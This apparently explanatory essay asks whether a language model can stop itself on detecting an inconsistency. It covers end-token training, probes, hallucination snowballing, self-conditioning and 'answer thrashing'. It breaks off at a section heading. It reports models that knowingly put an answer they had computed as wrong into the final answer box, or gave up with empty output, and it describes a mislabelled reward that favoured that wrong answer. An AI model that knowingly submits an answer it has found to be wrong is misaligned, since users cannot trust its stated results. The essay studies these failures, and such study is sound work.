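# Can a language model stop itself when it detects an inconsistency?

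## How a language model continues a text and how it ends one

A large language model continues a text by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. Chat assistants work this way, and so do reasoning models, which write out pages of reasoning before they answer. All of them make mistakes, and they often continue after a mistake that the same model would label as wrong if shown the sentence separately. Whether an internal signal could detect the mistake and stop the model depends partly on how these systems produce text and what makes them stop.

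### Tokens, training and the loop

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example using the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and most common words have their own token.

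Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. For a single document, the loss that Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out comes to

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; θ)

Here x₁, …, xₜ is the prefix, or everything in the context so far, and xₜ₊₁ is the token that followed it in the document. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the position adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss has no separate term for truth or consistency, so favoring true and consistent continuations lowers it only to the extent that they were more likely in the training text.

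To generate text, the model uses the prefix to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. A temperature setting controls the draw: close to zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, while higher values make other tokens more likely. The user's prompt is the first part of the sequence, and as Krishnamurthy remarks, it has no special status once generation starts. The model's own words feed into the next prediction just as the user's words do.

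In this ordinary loop, a model cannot delete tokens it has already generated. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), which proposes a training method with erasure, treats this as the main structural weakness, since an early error stays in place and may spread through the rest of the reasoning. A model can write a correction afterwards, but the error remains in the prefix and conditions every later token, and models sometimes generate further text defending it.

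Training on text gives a language model little practice at continuing from its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two procedures that are both called next-token prediction. During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text ("teacher forcing"), but in use it predicts from the text it has generated. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch, known as exposure bias, can turn one wrong token into a cascade of errors.

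### Ending is one more prediction

A response ends when the model produces a special end token. Developers place the same kind of token at the boundaries between training documents. Dräger (2026) points out in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* that during training it counts as "yet another token", with no loss term of its own. If the software always takes the top-scoring token, the text stops at the first position where the end token scores highest. If the software samples randomly, the text stops when it draws the end token.

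*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives what the end token's probability means. For a prefix y,

p(end | y) = P(the text is exactly y | the text begins with y)

The end token's probability estimates how often texts that begin this way also end here. It is only loosely related to whether y is any good. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) observes that the end token becomes competitive after summaries and concluding phrases. A confident wrong answer can also end with a concluding phrase.

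A training bug gives unusually clear evidence that models have to learn to end a text separately from learning to answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes an existing model that was trained on a further 200 billion tokens. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47 to 25 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks with strict answer formats. On 5,545 BBH questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the model began with the right answer 69% of the time, up from 50% before the extra training. But in 62.66% of the cases where it began with the right answer, it kept writing past it, often into what looked like the start of a new web page.

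The cause was a bug in the training code. End tokens made up 0.1% of the training data and were in the correct places, but the code left them out of the loss, so the model never got feedback for predicting one. When the developers changed only that setting and repeated the run, the share of right openings stayed at 69%, run-ons fell to 0.31% and the BBH score rose to 66. This is one model and one bug, but the single change affected the model's stopping without affecting its answering.

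Developers can also make a model too likely to stop early. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a study of models that write medical reports, found that giving the end token extra weight in training led to fewer reports that ran too long, but at the stronger settings more reports ended too early.

Something outside the model can also stop a text, such as a cap on length or a rule in the serving software that cuts off repeated patterns. Some decoding methods temporarily prevent the model from ending a text by excluding the end token.

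### Objective, text and later training

The common explanation that models don't stop at their mistakes because they only predict the next token does not distinguish between the training objective, the training text and the reinforcement learning that comes later.

The objective is the same whatever the text contains. If the training corpus came from writers who broke off whenever they contradicted themselves, the same loss would train a model to break off after contradictions.

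The training text is a more likely cause. Most of it is finished, and much of it is edited. Authors usually fix the errors they notice in a draft, so the published text doesn't show that they noticed them. Hardly anyone publishes an article that stops at the faulty sentence. This is an inference from how people write and publish, not a measured frequency, and there are exceptions (forum threads and transcripts are full of "sorry, I meant..."). But if it is roughly right, very few training examples have an end token right after an error.

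Reinforcement learning then changes the objective. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of language models, shows the usual order of training: pretraining on text, a midtraining stage, supervised finetuning, preference tuning and finally reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model generates whole responses and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human rankings or from a program that checks the final answer. Krishnamurthy writes the common objective as maximising expected reward minus a penalty for diverging too far from a reference model.

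Such a reward could be designed to favour halting, but a simple one doesn't. In nanochat, a small open-source training project that Krishnamurthy uses as an illustration, the maths reward is 1 when the final number matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Breaking off and answering wrongly both score 0, so a guess never scores lower than stopping.

### Hidden states, probes and causal interventions

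A language model processes the prefix through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position (4,096 numbers long in Krishnamurthy's figure for Llama-3). The model computes the scores for the next token directly from the last layer's vector at the latest position. The prefix affects the next token only through these hidden states, so an internal error signal would have to be in them. In standard models, the vector at a given position depends only on that position and earlier ones. If the computation at token 200 detects that token 50 was wrong, the vectors at token 50 therefore stay the same, and any correction has to take effect from token 200 onwards.

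A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one for errors, a researcher collects the hidden states from many solution steps, labels each step right or wrong, trains the classifier and tests it on steps it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on hidden states with no causal connection to the output, and that spurious correlations are likely because hidden states are such long vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews mixed evidence from two experiments. In one, adjusting the probed feature improved a model's subject–verb agreement, while the other led researchers to conclude that probes do not always find features the model uses.

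Causal interventions test whether a model uses information by changing something and observing the output. The standard method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the second prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the first. If the model is now more likely to continue with "Paris", that state carried the relevant information. Probing and patching can disagree. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, probes showed that hidden states encode information about later tokens. Interventions at the line break redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word before the break. *From Approximation to Emergence*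 (2026) notes that patching can also create hidden states unlike any that occur when the model runs normally, and can change several correlated variables at once.

An internal variable can control when a network stops, at least in a toy network. Dräger trained small recurrent networks, not the transformers behind today's large language models, to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce an end token. The networks' hidden states encoded the number of steps remaining. Dräger then fitted a transformation that shifts a state to its counterpart with one copy fewer to go, and applied it between copies. On new sequences, the otherwise unchanged network stopped one copy early with every symbol correct 94.4% of the time. An earlier study, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), also found that training on the end token led networks to track length. Neither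 study showed a network stopping because something had gone wrong.

### What would count as a stop-signal

"Something has gone wrong" needs narrowing. An inconsistency is a conflict between what the model has written and one of the following:

- Its prompt. Asked to translate a question, the model answers it instead, an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Or the prompt puts a meeting on Tuesday and the summary has Thursday.
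- Its earlier text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) gives the case of a response that sets out to describe Biden's record in office and then credits him with a tariff policy "during Trump's term".
- Its own computation. The hidden states carry 56 as the product of 7 and 8, and the text has 54.
- What it knows. The model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, though it gives Canberra when asked directly.

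A reader can spot a conflict with the prompt or with earlier text. Detecting the other two kinds requires access to the model's hidden states or further questions to the same model. Many false statements involve no inconsistency, so there is no conflict to detect, for example when the model's training data contained only the wrong date for a battle.

A stop-signal is an internal state that registers an inconsistency and causes the model to halt, retract or decline. Four conditions follow from that.

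1. Detection: the hidden states differ between consistent and inconsistent prefixes, in a way that holds up on new examples.
2. Causal effect: changing that state changes what the model does next.
3. An available halting action, such as the end token, a special token that withdraws earlier output, or a sentence declining to answer.
4. Reliability: few misses and few false alarms.

A successful probe meets only the first of these conditions. A model can stop by producing the end token, whether or not it has detected anything.

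In what psychologists call a "stop signal" experiment, people must cancel a response they have already begun to prepare. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (2019) sets out the standard model, in which a separate stop process races the go process and the first to finish wins. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, question whether the two processes are independent. The comparison illustrates what a language model's ordinary loop lacks, a second process that can cancel the first, but it is not evidence about language models.

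### How rarely a detector may misfire

A detector that checks every token must be very reliable, because it has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it misfires on sound text once per 1,000 tokens on average, independently at each token, and that any alarm halts the answer. The chance that a sound 1,000-token answer is completed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the detector wrongly halts about 63% of such answers. It would halt almost every sound answer of 10,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model. To keep false halts down to 5% of sound 1,000-token answers, the detector could misfire only about once in 19,500 tokens.

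Suppose that one answer in ten contains an inconsistency and that the detector catches all of them. Out of 1,000 answers, it would rightly halt 100 and wrongly halt about 570, so about 15% of its alarms would be justified.

Independence means that a misfire at one token doesn't change the chance of a misfire at any other. The calculation also assumes that this chance is the same at every token. Misfires in real detectors are probably not independent, since neighbouring hidden states share most of their prefix. If the same number of misfires came in bursts of ten, there would be one burst per 10,000 tokens, and the share of sound 1,000-token answers halted would drop to about 10%. Misfires might also be concentrated in one kind of answer, such as proofs in unusual notation, and halt nearly all of those.

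In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the same calculation as others have applied it to errors, where a 1% error rate per token would leave only 37% of 100-token texts error-free. They argue that errors cluster at the small share of tokens that depend on distant context, about 9% in natural text. Their paper draws on other people's findings without fitting the model to data, and it concerns errors rather than false alarms. Their objection is a reason to treat the 63% as the result of a stated assumption rather than as a forecast.

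Checking less often would also help. If a detector with the same misfire rate ran only at the end of each of 50 reasoning steps, it would halt about 5% of sound answers, but it could not catch an error until the end of the step containing it.

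## Models that defend a wrong first answer

A model sometimes makes a false statement that it rejects when asked about it separately, so missing knowledge does not explain every false statement. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4, both now long superseded. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The paper defines hallucination snowballing as a wrong answer followed by false supporting claims that the model can recognise as false on their own.

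### Questions that bring the answer forward

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Prime numbers. Each question asks whether a number is prime. All the numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes.
- Senators. Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The researchers removed the pairs with a real match, so the right answer is always no.
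- Flights. The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights connects two of them. The right answer is again always no.

When the right answer is fixed, a wrong answer tends to come with an easily checked claim, such as one about a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight.

Like people, the models usually said yes or no before explaining. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. A model has to compute that token in one pass through its layers, but testing a large number for primality or tracing a route takes many steps in sequence. Zhang and colleagues cite results from complexity theory that a single pass cannot solve either problem above a certain size, unless standard conjectures are false. The first token is therefore partly a guess, and the model conditions the rest of its answer on it. On average,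 ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong.

### From "No" to 13 × 751

One of the questions was whether 9791 is prime, which it is. GPT-4's first token was "No", which it then restated as "9791 is not a prime number". Next it wrote "It can be factored into", which only the whole numbers 1 and 9791 could complete correctly. It gave 13 × 751, which is 9763. The last digits alone rule this answer out, since 3 × 1 ends in 3 and 9791 ends in 1.

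The researchers then opened a new session, so the wrong answer was no longer in the prefix. They asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is by 751. GPT-4 answered no to both questions.

They did the same for the other wrong answers. ChatGPT extracted the factors and the senators' names, and a manual check of 30 extractions in each of those sets found no mistakes. The researchers picked out the invalid flights by hand. The table gives the number of wrong answers and how many contained a claim the model rejected in the new session.

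| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong | ChatGPT: recognised | GPT-4: wrong | GPT-4: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

The published averages over the three sets are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. The ChatGPT average should be about 66%, because the paper gives 68.6% for senators where its own counts give 64%. Results also vary widely between sets. ChatGPT failed to reject most of its false factorisations, so lack of knowledge remains a good explanation for those errors.

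This is incomplete evidence for a stop-signal. The researchers could see only text, so the experiment shows that a model can reject a claim when it reads it later, but not whether its hidden states registered the error during writing. The decisive claim in each check was also false, so a model that answered no to everything would have scored 100%. The figures therefore measure how often a model missed an error, but not how often it would reject a true claim. In rare cases, GPT-4 did admit a mistake and revise its answer.

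### Why a justification is likelier than a retraction

Most people who write "it can be factored into" are right and go on to give the factors. Suppose one in 20 is wrong, and one in 50 of those leaves a correction on the page. A retraction then follows the phrase in one text out of 1,000, and a well-fitted model gives it about that probability. These numbers are invented, but the probability is very small whenever errors are rare and few of them are corrected on the page.

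The model's own guesses on hard questions are wrong much more often than one time in 20. But nothing in the prefix marks the "No" as a guess, so the model continues as if a careful writer had written it. Zhang and colleagues suggest making retractions more likely by finetuning on examples that contain a wrong solution, then an apology and a correct solution.

The main experiments always took the top-scoring token, so a retraction ranked second would never appear. Random sampling barely helped. At temperature 0.9, GPT-4 still got 82% of the questions wrong and recognised 85% of the false claims afterwards.

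*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote the whole answer themselves, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that the hidden states may register that the text so far is wrong, and that this signal leads the model to continue with more errors. It does not test this interpretation by changing the hidden states.

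### Errors in the history cause further errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of a wrong prefix directly. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong.

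All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had largely overcome the difficulty with long contexts and were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

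This experiment changed the text directly, so it shows that errors in the prefix cause a change in what a model does next. The change is the opposite of what we would expect if errors prompted the model to stop. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the result does not show whether a model responds differently to its own mistakes.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of growth. Let q be the chance of an error at any step when all the earlier steps are right, and let c measure how much earlier errors raise it. The chance of an error at step t is then roughly

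qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the error rate rises from 1% at the first step to about 11% at step 50. The paper does not fit q or c to data, and the formula fails once the predicted rate approaches 1.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a counter that only goes up by one and found that models kept an accurate count where they fail at the running total, so the decay depends on how hard each step is. The running total is an artificial task. For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. They warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

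### Do larger models snowball more?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, argues that models do defend a wrong first answer. Models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers with their thinking mode switched off. A Claude model with web search split most of the answers into claims and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared claims that follow a supported claim with claims that follow an unsupported one. The table uses only answers that contain both kinds, which leaves out topics that a model knew nothing about.

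| Qwen3 model | Unsupported, after a supported claim | Unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Both error rates fall as models get larger. After an unsupported claim, the 8B model makes another one less often than the 0.6B model does. The rate after a supported claim falls faster, so the ratio between the two rates rises. The gap between them is 6 percentage points in the smallest model, 20 in the next smallest, and about 21 in the larger ones.

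The study's other main measure also needs careful reading, because it is a relative increase. On one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rises from the start to the end of an answer by 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model (from 63% to about 72%) and by 153% for the largest (from 11% to about 28%). The largest model is therefore still far more accurate at the end of an answer.

Neighbouring claims often concern the same small subject, so one false claim can follow another without the first causing the second. Chakrabarti therefore ran a causal test, with a larger model from the same family as a reference. For each candidate token x, the two models' disagreement is

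δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the tested model's probability and p_O the reference model's. The variance of δ is high when the two models agree on some candidates and disagree sharply on others. Wherever the tested model gave unusually little probability to the reference model's preferred token, the intervention reduced this variance for the next few tokens and kept the average disagreement the same. For Qwen3-8B, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13%. Across six models, the reduction was between 35% and 74%.

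A narrower test applied the change only between one false claim and the next claim, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. Those figures are hard to interpret because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false. Sampling the second claim again without the change would also have prevented some of the false claims, and the test had no condition that did this. The samples were also small, with 15 to 31 claims in each condition.

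Both tests leave the first false claim in place and use a better-informed model to change how the next tokens are chosen. They show that many later falsehoods were avoidable, but not that the first falsehood caused them. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes the main test as an upper limit rather than a usable method. The altered histories in the running-total experiment are cleaner evidence for self-conditioning. They are stronger evidence that larger models still self-condition than that the effect grows steadily with size.

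The model's uncertainty about its next token jumped at the first false claim, then lost half of that rise within one token. A detector that compares a claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt gave later false claims scores 28% to 34% lower than the first one. A stop-signal that relied on uncertainty would therefore be most likely to work at the first error. Chakrabarti concludes that the failure is "invisible to the model itself", but the study examined only output probabilities and repeated answers, and hidden states can carry information that appears in neither.

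### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, has a more general argument that long answers must fail, and it needs no snowballing. A slide by LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the chance of a correct answer drops to one half at about 693 tokens and to 14% at 2,000. Halving e only doubles the length a model can reach at the same accuracy. The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun repeated the conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

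Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same odds.

Both uses of the formula assume that every step has the same, independent chance of error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Arbuzov and colleagues propose two error rates instead, one for the k tokens that depend on distant context and one for the rest:

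P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the error rate is 1% at each key decision (e_key) and close to zero elsewhere (e_non), an answer with 20 key decisions is correct about 82% of the time, however long it is. This depends on the paper's hypothesis that the number of key decisions (k) levels off as answers grow.

Snowballing also means that errors are not independent, since one error makes others more likely. This does not lower LeCun's figure, because his formula counts an answer as lost at the first error and snowballing begins only after that. But snowballing does affect whether the model can recover, and the formula assumes it never does.

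That second assumption is the weaker one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems guided by a verifier. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 per token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.01 per token. As the text gets longer, the share of tokens for which the model is on course levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, rather than falling toward zero.

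Whether one bad token makes an answer wrong also depends on what counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it lies within a set distance of the reference, so an answer can contain a bad token and still be acceptable. For code, the distance is measured by the number of failed tests.

A model probably has to learn how to recover from a wrong first answer. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that this would take a vast number of examples of the model's own mistakes followed by corrections, which people are unlikely to write. The post replies that this is a problem with the training data, not with generating one token at a time.

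A stop-signal would remove the assumption that a model always continues after an error, but it would not change e, the error rate per token. Suppose answers are 1,000 tokens long and e = 0.001, so that 37% are correct and 63% are wrong. A signal that halted nine in ten of the wrong answers and never halted a correct one would leave 37% correct, 57% unfinished and 6% wrong. The gain would be much larger if the model could also retract the bad token and draw again. If the new draws were no worse than the old ones, about 0.0001 errors per token would get through and 90% of the answers would be correct.

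### Reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its working before its answer doesn't have to guess the answer in its first token. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, wrong answers fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Errors still snowballed within the working. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were two. To match that count, it then listed a third flight, which it rejected in a separate session. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers with this prompt, and 55 of them contained a claim that it could recognise as false.

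Training a model to reason before it answers works better than prompting it to. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their turn-100 test on Qwen3 models in thinking mode, accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not keep their accuracy stable.

They suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to continue the pattern in its context, or that the model starts each turn almost afresh because the software removes its earlier thinking from the history. The written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and hiding older turns from non-thinking models also improved their accuracy. If the second explanation is right, the models avoid repeating old errors by ignoring them and don't need to detect them.

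Telling models to verify their previous total at every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, worked less well. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better in the early turns, but their accuracy fell sharply after the checks used up their context.

The thinking-mode result also covers only errors in earlier answers. An error in the current chain of thought stays in the prefix, as the miscounted flights did. Some wrong results also carry over from turn to turn without snowballing. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to errors specific to long interactions. The largest group consists of turns that are correct in themselves but build on a wrong result from an earlier turn, so a detector that examined only the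 current step would miss the error.

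## Models that see the wrong word appear and write it again

In the snowballing experiments, the models rejected their false claims only in a new session. A model can also write a wrong answer, object to it in the next line and then write it again. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and gives an example in the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is the report on a model's testing that Anthropic publishes at release.

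### 24 computed, 48 written

The example is a transcript from Opus 4.6's training. The task was to find the area S of a triangle, and the model's working reached

−(1/2)S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model wrote S = 48 and put a tick beside it. It then redid the multiplication and got 24, but gave the final answer as 48 cm², and then wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident."

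In later rounds, the model gave 48, retracted it and gave 24, then wrote a complaint in capitals that it had typed 48 again. It attributed the error to a demon and proposed accepting 48 and moving on. After this reasoning, its short reply repeated the equation, derived S = 24, and put 48 in the answer box on the next line.

Detecting this conflict requires no outside knowledge, because the right answer appears several times in the prefix, including once directly above the box. Unlike GPT-4's "No" to the question about 9791, the wrong token here came after the model had reasoned correctly.

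### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic attributes the 48 to a mistake in the training data. The label (stored answer) for this problem was 48, so training gave a higher reward to responses ending in 48, and the model apparently memorised that answer. When the model later worked the problem out correctly, its result conflicted with the memorised answer. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

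Two tools for examining hidden states support this explanation. The first uses features, which are recurring patterns that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the hidden states. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes likelier. An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to an output token. Anthropic traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. The model had not yet produced any working, so a slip in the arithmetic could not have activated the feature.

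The second tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. Anthropic applied it to a token in the problem statement, and it described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

The two results agree, but they come from a single transcript. An attribution graph is an estimate, and an oracle's description can be plausible without being supported by the hidden state. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then put 24 in the box. Anthropic's description of the tracing doesn't include such a test.

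Because the label was wrong, training on this problem also gave a higher reward to a response that rejected 48 a dozen times but still ended with it than to one that corrected the answer to 24.

The prefix may have made the loop worse. Even a complaint about writing 48 adds the number to the context, and language models tend to repeat tokens that have already appeared. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found could add to this tendency. Both effects would help explain why the loop lasted so long, though the "say 48" feature is enough to explain how it started.

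In an interview before release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as a case where its computation is "overridden by something external to its reasoning". This is weak evidence about the mechanism, partly because Anthropic had given some of the interviewed copies either drafts of the card or the company's statement of Claude's intended values, or both. The description is also slightly inaccurate, because a memorised answer is external to the written working but is stored in the same parameters that produce the working.

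### Memorised sequences other than answers

Two months later, Anthropic revised its explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, describes training transcripts in which thrashing also occurred on text such as variable names in code. A wrong answer label does not explain those cases, so Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing.

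Suppose a common piece of code always uses the name "left" on its third line, but a particular program needs "right" there. The model could score "left" higher because the sequence is familiar. It writes "left", writes that this is wrong, and starts the line again. When it reaches the same point, "left" has the same score, so the model could repeat the error.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in something like 0.01% of transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. That would put the rate for Opus 4.6 at about 0.03%, or one transcript in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the correct output in its reply, but occasionally it gave up and returned a null answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic did not observe such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it does not expect thrashing to be at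 all common when either model is deployed.

Later system cards track related behaviours that are much more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes sustained uncertainty from outbursts of frustration. Opus 4.8 was prone to sustained uncertainty, while Mythos 5 was prone to outbursts. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) counts a transcript as sustained uncertainty when the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. The rate never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's post-training, but exceeded 10% early in Opus 4.8's. In one transcript, Opus 5 changed its mind 30 times on a probability problem for which it had found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It could write either number without difficulty but had no reason to prefer one, so these percentages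 are not newer estimates of thrashing.

### Hidden states during the loop

The model's complaints are output text, but a signal to stop would have to be an internal state. Anthropic found several features that were active during thrashing in Opus 4.6. One responds to self-deprecating admissions of a mistake, usually in speaking or typing, and was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. Another represents panic and anxiety.

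The panic feature would be a poor trigger for halting. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, many of which contained no expressed distress. Thrashing occurred in 0.03% of episodes, so even if the feature was active in all of those, a rule that halted on panic would stop about 14 other episodes for each thrashing one. Some of those other episodes might also have been going badly, but the feature is not specific to the repeated wrong token.

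For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the hidden states over 40 examples of thrashing and measured how strongly they represented emotion concepts. Representations of stubbornness and outrage spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the loop and returned to normal once the model recovered. Representations of calm and contentment fell at the first wrong answer and stayed low until the model recovered.

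So the hidden states track the episode. The high values in the middle of the loop are hard to interpret because the prefix is full of angry text by then, and any model reading it would represent anger. The spike at the first wrong answer is more informative because it comes at or near the start of the loop. But an average over 40 examples does not show that these states cause the retractions, and Anthropic does not report testing this by changing the states during thrashing.

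### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, a similar loop was easy to produce in ordinary chat. Theia Vogel asked GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, whether there is a seahorse emoji, and posted the results on vgel.me. Unicode, the standard that defines which characters and emoji exist, doesn't include one. In a typical failure, the model says that there is a seahorse emoji, prints a fish or a horse, retracts it and tries again, sometimes many times.

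The model's initial belief that a seahorse emoji exists is an ordinary mistake. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons for it from Vogel: many people in the training data believe the emoji exists, and it is a reasonable guess given how many other sea animals have one. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. The model has no inconsistency to detect until it writes "here it is" and a tropical fish appears, because up to that point its statement matches what it has learned.

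Vogel used a method called the logit lens to show why models "go into doom loops over a nonexistent emoji", as the summary on vgel.me puts it. The logit lens takes the output step that turns the last layer's hidden state into token scores, or logits, and applies it to the hidden state of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result ranks tokens by the scores the model would give them if it stopped computing at that layer. Comparing the rankings from layer to layer shows how a prediction forms. Earlier layers were not trained to be read this way, so the rankings can be noisy. Like a probe, they show what a state contains but not whether the model uses it.

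In the seahorse case, the layers prepare the token in a sensible way, by building a hidden state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation by Brian Huang, who compares this with writing an ordinary word. To output "hello", a model has to construct a hidden state similar to the output vector for "hello", and the output layer then converts that state into the token. The model does the same for a seahorse emoji, but the output matrix has no row that matches the combined state.

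The lens requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. They can only infer from those models' similar behaviour that the same thing happens inside them.

### From the hidden state to the nearest token

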